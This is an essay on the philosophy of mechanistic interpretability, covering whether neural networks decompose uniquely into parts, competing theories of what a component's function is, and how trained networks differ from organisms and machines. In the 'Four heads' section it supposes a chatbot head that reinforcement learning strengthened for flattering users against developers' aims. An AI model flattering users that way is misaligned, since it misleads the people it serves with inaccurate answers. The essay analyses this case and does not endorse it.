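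Geiger and colleagues suggest judging maps by generalisation and prediction. The experiments on Pythia support this. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names, apparently because it had memorised its training examples instead of finding a variable that the model uses. Restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough by itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

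### What stays the same when the parts vary

Many of these explanations passed because the tests were lenient, and some of the same studies also tried stricter tests. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used a different search method and changed only what the circuit had to preserve. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits had to get the names right, and by 34% when they had to preserve the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The circuits in the stricter test were also larger, with an average of 498 edges instead of 320, but the extra edges would increase the overlap expected by chance by less than one percentage point.

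Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter circuits agree because they include edges unrelated to choosing a name. They may be partly right, but an explanation of how the model completes the sentence should also cover why it considers a name at all. The three-edge circuit shows how few edges are needed to compare two names.

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of interpretations also fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models use the same weights for thousands of tasks, so they may allow fewer competing explanations of each one. VPD's requirement that the rest of the network be removable in any combination would exclude more candidates, since a circuit selected because it works with the rest of the network switched off need not work when some of the rest is active.

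Different sets of parts may cover the same space. One can describe a position on a map by its distances north and east, or equally well by its distances north-east and north-west. Similarly, Leask and colleagues could replace groups of units in a small autoencoder with the corresponding groups from a larger one, and on average the reconstruction improved. If later layers read from the whole space, it may be a mistake to ask which single directions are real.

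An algorithm may also be more stable than the parts that carry it out. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then compare the models' internal activity, ignoring differences that a linear transformation would remove. The score is 1 if a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model, and 0 if its own variants are always closer.

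The researchers first tried this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They had built the models from six known procedures, four that sort the list and two that count. Models with the same procedure scored high. Models with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting models.

On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. The Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters fell in the same group, which agrees with earlier findings that Pythia models of different sizes share a circuit. If they do, researchers could learn something about the large model by studying the small one.

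The evidence from real models is weaker than that from the small transformers. Models in one family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activity similar even if they use different algorithms. The method also requires a list of irrelevant components, which comes from the circuit searches whose results vary so much. Still, the low score between families shows that the test does not give a high score to every pair of models that solve the same task.

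Once researchers have chosen which ability to explain and how precisely to explain it, experiments can rule out many candidate descriptions. Nobody has shown that experiments would rule out all but one, and the remaining descriptions may form a family that shares an algorithm or a space.

### Parts with several functions

Some philosophers argue that systems in which a part's function depends on its surroundings do not decompose at all, and that scientists should explain them by their overall dynamics or patterns of connection. Attention heads that do different things on different tasks might seem to support this view.

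Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that the argument works only against *atomism*, the view that we can say what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and that explanation always runs from the functions of individual parts to the behaviour of the whole. He agrees that both claims are false of the brain. For example, researchers long regarded area MT in the visual cortex as a motion area, but 94% of its cells also respond to depth. Its activity predicts animals' judgements of depth, and stimulating it can change those judgements. Dividing the area into a motion part and a depth part would not save atomism, because the same cells respond to both.

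Burnston argues that decomposition needs much less than atomism. It is enough that we can say what each part does in a given context, and that parts differ in how their functions change between contexts. Most of the work is then finding which changes of context matter. For example, the visual area MT represents depth whether or not an object is moving, so this function holds across a range of situations.

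Contextualism suits attention heads well, because a head that supports the right answer on one task and suppresses it on another can have a definite role in each, provided researchers can say when it switches. But it does not explain the result from Chen and colleagues, who found different sets of parts for one function in the same context. Contextualism only allows one part to have different functions in different contexts.

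### Levels that cut across each other

A division into parts also places those parts on levels, and the levels may not be unique either. Dewhurst and Isaac give an example from the brain. Neurons usually influence one another through synapses, and two neurons interacting this way are on the same level. But a group of neurons can also create an electric field that affects when another neuron fires, which is called ephaptic coupling. The field depends on the whole group, so the group is on the same level as the target neuron, and each neuron in the group is one level lower. If a neuron sends a signal to the target through a synapse and also contributes to the field, it is on the same level as the target by one analysis and below it by the other.

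Scientists still disagree about how much ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain. But both processes can help make the same neuron fire, so choosing a single thing to explain does not remove the conflict. Dewhurst and Isaac conclude that the two hierarchies can include all the same causes but differ in their levels.

Something very similar happens in a transformer. An earlier head can write a direction into the residual stream that a later head reads, which puts the two heads on the same level. But before the later head reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it by an amount that depends on everything in it. Through this rescaling, the combined contributions of all the earlier components affect the later head, and the earlier head's contribution is only one part of that combination. The direction and the rescaling can both affect the same prediction.

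Heads and parameter subcomponents overlap, but neither kind of part contains the other, so neither is on a lower level. In Goodfire's small language model, the query subcomponent behind the attention to recent tokens is spread across several heads, and each of those heads contains pieces of many subcomponents. A researcher would need the division into heads to study what a head passes on, but the division into subcomponents to remove the attention to recent tokens.

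## Can a component that nobody designed have a function?

Researchers could agree on how to divide a network and still disagree about whether its parts are *for* anything. The heart pumps blood and makes a beating sound, but we usually count only the pumping as its function. If a heart stops pumping, we also think that something has gone wrong with it, not just that it now does something else.

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, follows the philosopher Karen Neander in separating two senses of "function". In the *minimal* sense, a function is any activity that a thing's structure makes possible. The kneecap, for example, lets the knee extend. A kneecap crushed in an accident loses that function, but in this sense it isn't malfunctioning. A *proper function* is what a thing is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. Only proper functions contrast with side effects,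 and a part can have a proper function that it is unable to perform.

On the usual view, hearts get their proper functions from evolution, and the gears of a clock get theirs from a clockmaker. The source of a function is less clear for head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. The people who built the model decided how many heads it would have and that each would move information between positions, but nobody decided that this head would attend one position back. If it has a function, that function might come from what the head does now, how training produced it, or what people want from the model.

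### When almost any effect can be a function

On Cummins's definition, a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain a chosen ability. The best argument for this definition is that it doesn't depend on the part's history. A researcher who downloads a model without any record of its training can still test whether a part has a given function. If two companies produced identical weights in different ways, the same heads would have the same functions in both models, which seems right if we want to know how the models work. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations*, applies this approach even to representations in the brain, where philosophers commonly assume we need a notion of function that allows for error.

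A drawback of this definition is that almost any effect can count as a function. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, gives the example of myasthenia gravis, which causes paralysis by disrupting receptors in the muscles that normally help them contract. If researchers want to explain the paralysis, the receptors belong in the explanation, so the definition allows causing paralysis to be one of the receptors' functions.

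Cummins's warning against trivial analyses may explain why a dropped vase doesn't have the function of falling, as Garson notes, but it doesn't exclude diseases, which can be as complex as healthy processes. Craver accepts this consequence and says that heart disease has mechanisms too. For Garson, a mechanism must serve a function, so heart disease is what happens when the mechanism for circulating blood breaks down.

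The heads that Wang calls cancellers raise the same issue because they have a role in a model's wrong answers. Giving them this role is harmless as long as nobody infers that they are *supposed* to produce wrong answers. But under this definition we also cannot say that a head has failed. If someone altered head 4.11 so that it attended two positions back, we could say only that it had lost one role and perhaps gained another.

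### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

On the *selected-effects theory*, a part's function is the effect for which selection recently favoured it. Zebra stripes, for example, seem to deter biting flies from landing. If striped zebras left more offspring for this reason, deterring flies helps explain why zebras have stripes. The theory also allows for malfunction, because a part can have a function due to its history even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function.

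Iwan Williams rejects an influential view on which training does for AI systems what natural selection does for organisms. He does so in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk on the programme of the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). To judge the view, we need to look at what training does to a weight.

At each step, the training procedure measures the model's prediction error, or loss $L$, on a batch of text. It then changes every weight $w$ as follows:

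$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The derivative measures how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, and the small number $\eta$ sets the step size. If increasing the weight would lower the loss, the update increases it.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training as a search for the network with the lowest training error among all those with the same architecture but different weights. Gradient descent does this by adjusting one network, without ever building the others. So although the search sounds like selection among a huge number of variants, nothing reproduces and no variant dies out. The traditional selected-effects theory requires reproduction, so it seems to rule out training as a source of functions.

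Gradient descent also doesn't wait for a part to succeed. Suppose that two heads in the same layer contribute amounts $a$ and $b$ to a prediction, and that the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2$$

The loss is zero when the two heads' contributions, $a$ and $b$, add up to 1. If we treat $a$ and $b$ as weights, each step raises both by $\eta(1-a-b)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and both contributions at zero, the first step raises each to 0.1, although neither head has contributed anything yet. The change depends on what a contribution *would* do, whereas stripes spread among zebras because of what stripes had already done.

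Some of this matters less if selection doesn't require reproduction, as Garson has long argued. On his *generalised selected-effects theory*, a function is an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction, or differential *retention*, in a population. Neurons in the hippocampus don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this can give them new functions. He says the same of learning by trial and error. If an infant learns that a piercing cry attracts its father better than a quieter one, and so keeps using the piercing cry, attracting the father becomes a function of that cry.

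Training can retain useful weights while others shrink toward zero. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.01%, a weight that no longer affects the loss falls to 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000. A useful weight shrinks too, but the gradient pushes it back up. So an attention head that attends to the previous position may keep its weights partly because attending there continues to lower the loss.

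However, many things last longer than others without acquiring a function. On a beach, soft rocks erode and hard ones remain. We don't say that a rock's hardness is there to resist erosion, or that the rock has malfunctioned if it erodes anyway. Garson first replied that the rocks on a beach are not a population because they do not affect one another's chances of lasting. His critics then described rocks that do affect one another's chances, because they knock together in a rockfall or a rock tumbler.

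In his 2024 paper, Garson therefore adds a condition. The members of a population must be of the same type, and each member's use of some common resource must affect the others' ability to use it. For example, an animal at a pool can leave less water for the rest, or help them reach it. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet the condition because they don't compete for any resource.

Heads in the same layer come close to meeting this condition. In the example above, if one head already contributes 0.9, the next step raises the other head's contribution by only 0.01 instead of 0.1. The remaining loss is like the water in the pool, because once one head removes some of the error, another head can no longer reduce that part.

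But the comparison is strained. MLP neurons can reduce the same error as heads, though they are a different type of component. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises a similar difficulty for Garson about organisms that compete with other species. Heads also never disappear during training, and GPT-2 small has 144 both before and after. Instead, patterns of weights last or fade, and it is unclear how to count these patterns as members of a population.

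Selection and training may also explain different things. Garson thinks natural selection explains why stripes occur among zebras at all. He doubts that it explains why any particular zebra has stripes, which he attributes to what that zebra inherited and how it developed. The question of why head 4.11 attends one position back is about an individual, and gradient descent can explain it because it changed that head's weights. In this respect, training resembles an animal's development or learning more than the evolution of its species.

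Reinforcement learning, which companies use to improve chatbots after the first stage of training, fits the selected-effects theory better. In a typical version, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Here the variants really exist, like the infant's different cries, but they are answers rather than components, and the components still change by gradient descent.

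One could avoid the question by using Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions. A *direct* function comes from a thing's own history of selection, while a *derived* function comes from the function of whatever produced it. Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, uses this distinction to explain how synapses can have functions even though they don't reproduce. The brain's pruning mechanism has the function of producing useful synapses, and the synapses it leaves in place inherit functions from it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, also argues that derived functions can cover the products of selection within an organism's lifetime.

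A head could get a derived function in the same way. Researchers have copied gradient descent from one project to the next because it lowers prediction error, so lowering prediction error is plausibly its function. The heads it shapes to do this would inherit that function, whether or not the shaping counts as selection. We would still need experiments to show that a particular head lowers the error by marking each token with the one before it.

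Training probably isn't selection in the traditional sense, and it meets Garson's extended definition only if we are generous about what counts as a population. But a head's effect on the loss helps explain why the head is the way it is, and this kind of explanation is what attracted philosophers to selection.

### Minerals in Roman concrete

A language model also fits the usual definition of an artifact, which is an object someone makes intentionally to accomplish a purpose (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so its parts may get their functions from people. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes some accounts of artifact function that appeal to designers' intentions and others that appeal to users' practices and goals. Basing function on designers' intentions is controversial even for ordinary objects. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and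 Their Functions*, calls the idea that an artifact's function depends on its maker's intentions "fatally flawed".

Hurshman raised a further problem for opaque networks in 2024, which Williams tries to answer. A watchmaker has beliefs about what a spring will do in a watch, but engineers who train a network have no such beliefs about its components, because they don't know how these will work. Hurshman therefore argued that the components have no functions derived from intentions.

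Williams replies that intentions can give parts their functions indirectly. An AI system's *deployment function* is what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next token. A component then has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, even if nobody knows about F.

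Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Researchers have found that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have known about these structures. Yet they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates are part of the reason it does. He concludes that one function of the minerals is to form plates.

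This is a good answer to Hurshman's objection as Williams presents it, since it would be odd if the minerals acquired a function only when someone put the concrete under a microscope. But the example does not show that intentions matter rather than history. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbours lasted, the concrete's durability helps explain why the recipe survived, and a selected-effects theorist could give the minerals the same function.

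Deployment functions also solve the problem of the paralysed muscles, at least for artifacts. Cummins lets researchers explain any ability they choose, while Williams allows only what people design, deploy or use the system to do. On Williams's account, the cancellers have no function in producing wrong answers, because nobody wants those answers.

Williams's main argument against plain causal roles is that deployment functions allow for malfunction. Taken literally, his definition doesn't quite allow for it. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes by doing F. A head that stops doing F no longer contributes in that way, so it no longer has that function, and its failure to do F doesn't count as a malfunction.

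Williams also writes that a malfunctioning component fails to make its "characteristic contribution", which suggests we could fix the definition by saying that a head's function is what it *usually* contributes. Similarly, in Christopher Boorse's theory of biological functions, a trait's function is its statistically typical contribution to a goal of the organism. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a related account, in which functions are contributions to goals, as an alternative to both causal roles and selected effects.

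We can easily measure what part of a network typically does, because a company runs the same weights on millions of prompts. If a head marks repeated names on 99% of the prompts where doing so would help, we can call the other 1% malfunctions. But a head that never works has no usual contribution, so on this account it cannot malfunction. A heart that has been defective from birth can malfunction, because most other hearts work. To say the same about the head, we would have to compare it with something else, such as an earlier version of the model in which the head worked, which would make its function depend on history after all.

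Deployment functions also seem incomplete until someone names the people whose purposes count, just as Cummins's functions are incomplete until someone names an ability. Under Williams's definition, it is enough that people design, deploy or use a system for something. So if a swindler uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, writing them is one of its deployment functions. A head that helps the chatbot refuse such requests contributes to what the developers want but interferes with what the swindler wants.

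### Four heads

Four invented heads show where the theories disagree. Suppose that all of them belong to a chatbot.

| Head | Causal role | Selected effect | Deployment function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names:** training reinforced it for tracking who is who, and it still helps answer questions | function | function | function |
| **Idle:** it helped early in training but now does nothing | no function | function only if the help was recent | no function |
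| **Line breaks:** training reinforced it for tracking them, and this happens to help a company sort emails | function in sorting | sorting is a side effect | function in sorting |
| **Flattery:** training reinforced it for flattering users, which the developers do not want | function in flattering | function in flattering | no function, unless someone uses the chatbot for flattery |

The theories agree about the names head until it breaks. Suppose the company rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to run, and the head stops working. On the selected-effects theory, the head still has its function but is malfunctioning. On Cummins's definition, it has lost its function. On Williams's view, it malfunctions if we judge it by its usual contribution before the rounding. Engineers would surely say that the rounding damaged the head, which is easier to express on the two theories that allow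 for malfunction.

Whether the idle head has a function depends on what "recently" means. Selected-effects theorists include the word because a trait can outlive its usefulness. In evolution, recency can be roughly measured in generations, but nobody has said how many training steps ago is recent. The question may be less pressing in a long enough run, because weight decay would gradually erase an idle head. Researchers should also check that the head is really idle. Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit do very little until other heads are missing, and a head that seems useless on ordinary prompts could matter on rare ones.

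Suppose the company sorts emails into billing questions and technical ones, and billing emails happen to contain more line breaks. The line-break head is then useful by luck, because it raises the score for "billing" when it detects many line breaks. Cummins and Williams would both say it has a function in the sorting. Under the selected-effects theory, its only function is the one for which training reinforced it, perhaps predicting where the next line will begin.

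Now suppose that the company changes its email form, so the billing emails lose their extra line breaks and the sorting gets worse. The head still tracks line breaks perfectly, but Williams's view might lead us to say that it is malfunctioning, because it no longer makes its usual contribution. The selected-effects theory describes this better. On that theory, the head still performs its function, and the company was relying on a side effect. To repair the sorting, however, the company needs to know how the head had been affecting the scores, which an analysis of causal roles can show.

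The flattery head is the most important case for AI safety. Suppose that human raters preferred flattering answers, so reinforcement learning strengthened the head. On the selected-effects theory, flattery is its function and it is working well. On Williams's view, it has no function if the developers and users want accurate answers. It isn't malfunctioning either, because it never made a useful contribution that it now fails to make, so the system is failing even though none of its parts has broken.

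Some tumours can resist treatment by changing which proteins they produce. Garson thinks this resistance has a function for the tumour but not for the patient. Similarly, one could say that the flattery head has a function relative to the raters' scores but not the developers' aims. The analogy is loose, because a tumour's cells have interests of a sort in surviving and a scoring procedure has none.

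Two stages of training can also give one head conflicting functions. A head might first learn from ordinary text to predict how polite letters continue, and then learn from the raters to flatter users even when this makes the model's answers less accurate. Garson does not think such conflicts count against his theory. He suggests that the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex and then learned to pursue cocaine instead.

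Hurshman's own theory of artifacts, in *Artifacts and intervention* (2023), gives another answer. Under this theory, an artifact's functions are the effects that help its kind to persist. If a chatbot's flattery keeps customers coming back, and the company keeps the chatbot running because they do, then flattery is one of the chatbot's functions, even if everyone at the company would deny it.

### Which theory researchers rely on

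Interpretability researchers mostly rely on causal roles. In the study of the circuit for choosing "Mary", for example, the researchers picked an ability (working out who received a drink), intervened on the heads, and described what each one contributed. They did not examine how training had produced those heads, and nobody had deployed GPT-2 small for this ability.

Williams argues that deployment functions match the field's aims better than selected effects do. Researchers want to predict failures, correct unwanted behaviour and build more useful models, so they care about what a component contributes to the tasks we now use the model for. He is right that these aims are mostly not historical, but causal roles are not historical either, and they also cover behaviour that nobody wants. A researcher who studies how a model deceives people needs to assign roles to the components involved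 in the deception. On Williams's view, many of those components would have no function in it.

Purposes matter mainly when researchers choose what to explain and decide what counts as a mistake, while training matters when they ask why a component exists. *Copy Suppression*, for example, explained why a head lowers the score of the right answer in sentences about Mary and John by showing that the head improves predictions on ordinary text. This looks like a selected-effects explanation, since ordinary text is roughly what the model learned from. But the researchers measured the head's effects in the finished model. To show that training strengthened the head because of those effects, they would also have needed evidence from training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* comes closer to providing such evidence because it traced induction heads to particular training examples.

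Often the choice of theory makes no difference. For example, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one much more often when an added sentence mentioned "Mary" again, so that both names occurred twice. If the circuit's heads were still signalling repeated names, none of them malfunctioned on any of the three theories, and looking for a broken head would be pointless.

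The choice does matter when we ask whether a component represents something incorrectly. Many philosophers tie representation to function. On one version, certain activity in a frog's brain represents flies because carrying information about flies helped the frog's ancestors. A component can then misrepresent by failing to carry the information it has the function of carrying.

Suppose a model's training text often repeats the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and some component makes the model repeat it. If the component's function comes from training, it may be working correctly, because it helps predict what people write. If its function comes from a company's use of the model to answer factual questions, it is making an error. The two theories therefore disagree about whether the component accurately represents what people say or inaccurately represents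 what is visible from the Moon.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, gives a reason to distrust the answer from training. He argues that theories of this kind became credible by explaining animals that evolution had selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and that they lose their explanatory force for systems selected to produce adequate language. For example, a model may lower its loss by repeating a popular myth, whereas a frog goes hungry if it mistakes a pellet for a fly.

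Deployment functions have the opposite limitation. Garson points out that explaining representation in terms of functions that depend on intentions is circular, because intentions are themselves representations. Williams's theory can still explain how a model's states get their content from human purposes, but it cannot show that a model represents anything independently of those purposes.

The choice can also affect how developers try to fix a model. In *Artifacts and intervention*, Hurshman argues that calling something an artifact's function has implications for how people should intervene when the artifact has undesired effects. If developers regard flattery as a malfunction, they may look for damage and try to restore an earlier state. But if training reinforced the flattery head for flattering people, there is no damage to find. If the developers removed the head but kept training with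 the same raters, gradient descent would still favour flattery and could build it into other heads, so they would also have to change what the raters reward.

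## How does a trained network differ from an organism or a machine as something to take apart?

Engineers repairing an unfamiliar machine can look for its blueprint, but biologists have none and must find out by experiment how an organism is organised. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should study it as biologists study organisms. People choose a network's architecture and training data, but its parts acquire their roles during training.

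The main example from Chris Olah and his colleagues is a group of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families by what they respond to, then followed the weights back from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. They found that simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine into the curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were responding to particular curved objects instead, the researchers tested them with artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. One researcher then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the same plan, and it responded much as the original did. The network uses about 50,000 parameters to carry out this algorithm, which can be described in a few sentences.

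This was a favourable case because, as Kästner and Crook note, the designers of such classifiers chose an architecture that suits the way images are built up from simpler shapes. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, sees no principled reason for the same strategy to fail for neural networks in general, since it has succeeded in biology and brains inspired the networks. But it succeeds in biology because organisms can be divided fairly well into parts, and the reasons they can may not apply to networks.

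Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, notes that a machine can be on or off and usually has well-bounded parts, while natural mechanisms are always active and their parts may be spread out. A trained network is inactive between runs, like a machine, but its parts can be as spread out as an organism's.

### Two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the best-known explanation of why complex systems have separable parts. It describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches with 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds groups of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten of these into a larger group, and finally joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. An interruption undoes only the group he is working on.

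Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. On average, Tempus places about 2.3 million parts for every watch he finishes, while Hora places fewer than 1,200. (Simon's own rough estimate of the ratio, 4,000 to one, is about double the correct figure.) Simon concludes that complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, so most complex systems in nature should consist of subsystems within subsystems.

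Herbert Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them. His example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature is uneven at first, it soon evens out within each room, while differences between rooms last for days. Over a few hours, we can study one room almost as if the others did not exist. Over several days, the rooms affect one another, but we need to know only the average temperature of each.

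The watchmaker argument depends on interruptions destroying unfinished work, so it doesn't apply to gradient descent. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time, and stopping halfway leaves the partly trained network intact.

Another of Simon's examples is closer to training. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. The gradient provides something like a click for every weight at every step, although the best setting for one weight shifts as the others change. With this guidance, training can reach a good solution without passing through any stable subassemblies.

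Near-decomposability only partly fits a transformer. The rooms in Simon's building have time to settle before they affect one another, but each component of a transformer acts only once in a forward pass. A network could still have groups of components with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The architecture does little to encourage such groups, because every component can read what any component in an earlier layer has added to the residual stream.

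Simon points out that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. He also warns that if there are important complex systems without this structure, they may largely escape our understanding. So we need some other reason to expect a trained network to have separable parts.

### What makes separate parts worth having

Engineers keep a car's brakes separate from its radio so that a team can build, test and replace the brakes independently. Training usually doesn't reward a network for this kind of separation, because two networks with the same outputs have the same prediction error, even if only one of them has separate parts for separate jobs.

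Nobody designs organisms to be repairable either, but other pressures can separate their parts. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved simulated logic circuits with two pairs of inputs. One goal was to report whether the inputs differed within both pairs, and the other was to report whether they differed within at least one pair. With a fixed goal, evolution usually produced working circuits without clearly separate parts. When the goal alternated every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate part for comparing each pair, which let them adapt to the new goal by changing only a few connections.

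In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) obtained separate parts without changing the goal. Their networks received a few pixels as input and had to recognise patterns on the left and on the right. Networks selected only for performance tended to mix the two sides. When selection also penalised connections, the networks became much more modular, and many processed the two sides separately. Connections are a burden for real organisms too, since nerve fibres take up space and use energy.

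Both teams chose problems that divide neatly in two, so their results show what can produce separate parts when the task allows it. Neither pressure is strong in ordinary language-model training. The mixture of texts stays broadly similar for long periods, and the model has to handle all of it at once instead of switching between goals. A company may change the goal later, when it turns the model into a chatbot, but only a few times rather than every few training steps.

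There is also little pressure on a network to use few connections. Ordinary chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so leaving a connection out saves no time. Weight decay penalises large weights, but in its simplest form it penalises the sum of their squares, which can encourage a network to spread a job over several connections. For example, if a neuron needs a signal of strength 1 and four earlier neurons already carry identical copies of it, using one connection of weight 1 gives a sum of 1, while using four connections of weight 1/4 gives a sum of only 1/4.

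| | One connection with weight 1 | Four connections with weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal received | 1 | 1 |
| Number of connections | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.25 |

A penalty on the number of connections would favour the arrangement on the left, as it did in the evolved networks, whereas weight decay favours the one on the right.

Using a weight for two tasks takes no more resources than using it for one. Sharing can cause interference, but superposition keeps the interference small when the tasks rarely occur together. Sharing also leaves capacity for other tasks, so training may favour it even though an engineer would avoid it.

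Unlike a network, an organism also has to grow and reproduce. It builds its body from a limited set of genes, which encourages reuse, as when the same instructions serve for both hands. Training can set each weight in a network separately, so the network could learn the same thing twice in different places. An organism's descendants also have to survive mutations, whereas a network needs to work only with the weights it has.

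### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved network with one trained by gradient descent. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Researchers can also record any neuron's activity at every pixel and display it as a picture, which shows how the image builds up from layer to layer.

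The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. The software then mutated the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users did not start with a fixed target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

The researchers converted this network into an ordinary layered one, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks look different even though the images they produce look identical.

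| | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | appears early and persists | absent until the output layer |
| Patterns inside the network | recognisable parts, such as the eyes and mouth | an irregular patchwork |
| Effect of changing one weight | often a sensible change, such as a wider mouth or a wink | a meaningless distortion |

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because the network draws each side of the skull separately instead of drawing one and reusing it, and entangled because changing one thing also disturbs others. Rotating the activity into different coordinates didn't reveal a tidier organisation, so the disorder doesn't seem to come only from looking at individual neurons.

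The comparison tells us little about how large models are organised, because it involves a handful of small networks that each draw one picture, and people guided the evolution. The test of changing single weights also favours the evolved network, because Picbreeder's software had been changing weights at random for many generations while users kept the results they liked. Gradient descent never selects for networks that still work after such changes. But the difference in the neurons' patterns doesn't depend on this test.

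Gradient descent may not be the cause either. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, networks that evolved towards a fixed target image, without people choosing, were also bloated. The researchers suspect that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before the skull itself, and later images could build on it. A network that has to match a skull from the start has no such reason to learn symmetry first.

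Their evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which they take as a sign of separate procedures for adding different things. They tried each question only three times. The errors could also come from a single procedure that received worse information about the animals, and we would need experiments inside the model to distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly, but we can't tell from this whether its procedures had merged or it had just learned more of them.

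Several groups have since tried to find out what causes the difference. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, and found that one resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent. Changing its weights usually still produced something like a skull, but no weights neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

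Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, studied how a network's wiring affects the patterns inside it. When they kept the evolved network's connections but trained new weights by gradient descent, partly symmetric patterns appeared. They then took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining it each time. This reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. They scored the result by altering each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture was still recognisable. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods of removing weights all scored zero, so having few connections is not enough. The score also fell quickly when they made the network shallower or deeper than its best depth, which differed from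 picture to picture.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a penalty to training without changing the network's wiring. While the main network learns, a small second network tries to compress and then rebuild the main network's activity, and training penalises the main network for the second one's errors. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns, which is unsurprising because the penalty favours regularity. Transformers that learned division modulo 97 gave a more telling result. With the best version of the penalty, they needed about 12 times fewer training steps to solve unseen examples than networks without it, even when those networks also had weight decay.

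These results suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions if something in the wiring or the training encourages them. They do not show that regular patterns always mean separable parts, because a pattern can be simple and symmetric even if the neuron that produces it contributes to several jobs.

### Explaining a network from its training

Kumar and colleagues' explanation of the skull depends on what the network's ancestors learned first. Naomi Saphra has argued that interpretability researchers should use this kind of history much more. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she describes small birds that feed the cuckoo chicks in their nests. For centuries, Europeans thought the birds were being hospitable. Only an account of how cuckoos evolved shows that they are victims. Similarly, researchers who look only at a finished model may invent a purpose for a leftover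 from training.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which Saphra co-wrote, describes experiments on the training of language models that fill in missing words. Partway through training, some attention heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words, and the models' grasp of grammar improved soon afterwards. Preventing this pattern throughout training harmed their grammar, but preventing it only briefly, early on, produced a better final model. So the pattern was useful, but it competed with other useful things the model could have been learning. Removing the heads from a finished model could not have revealed this competition.

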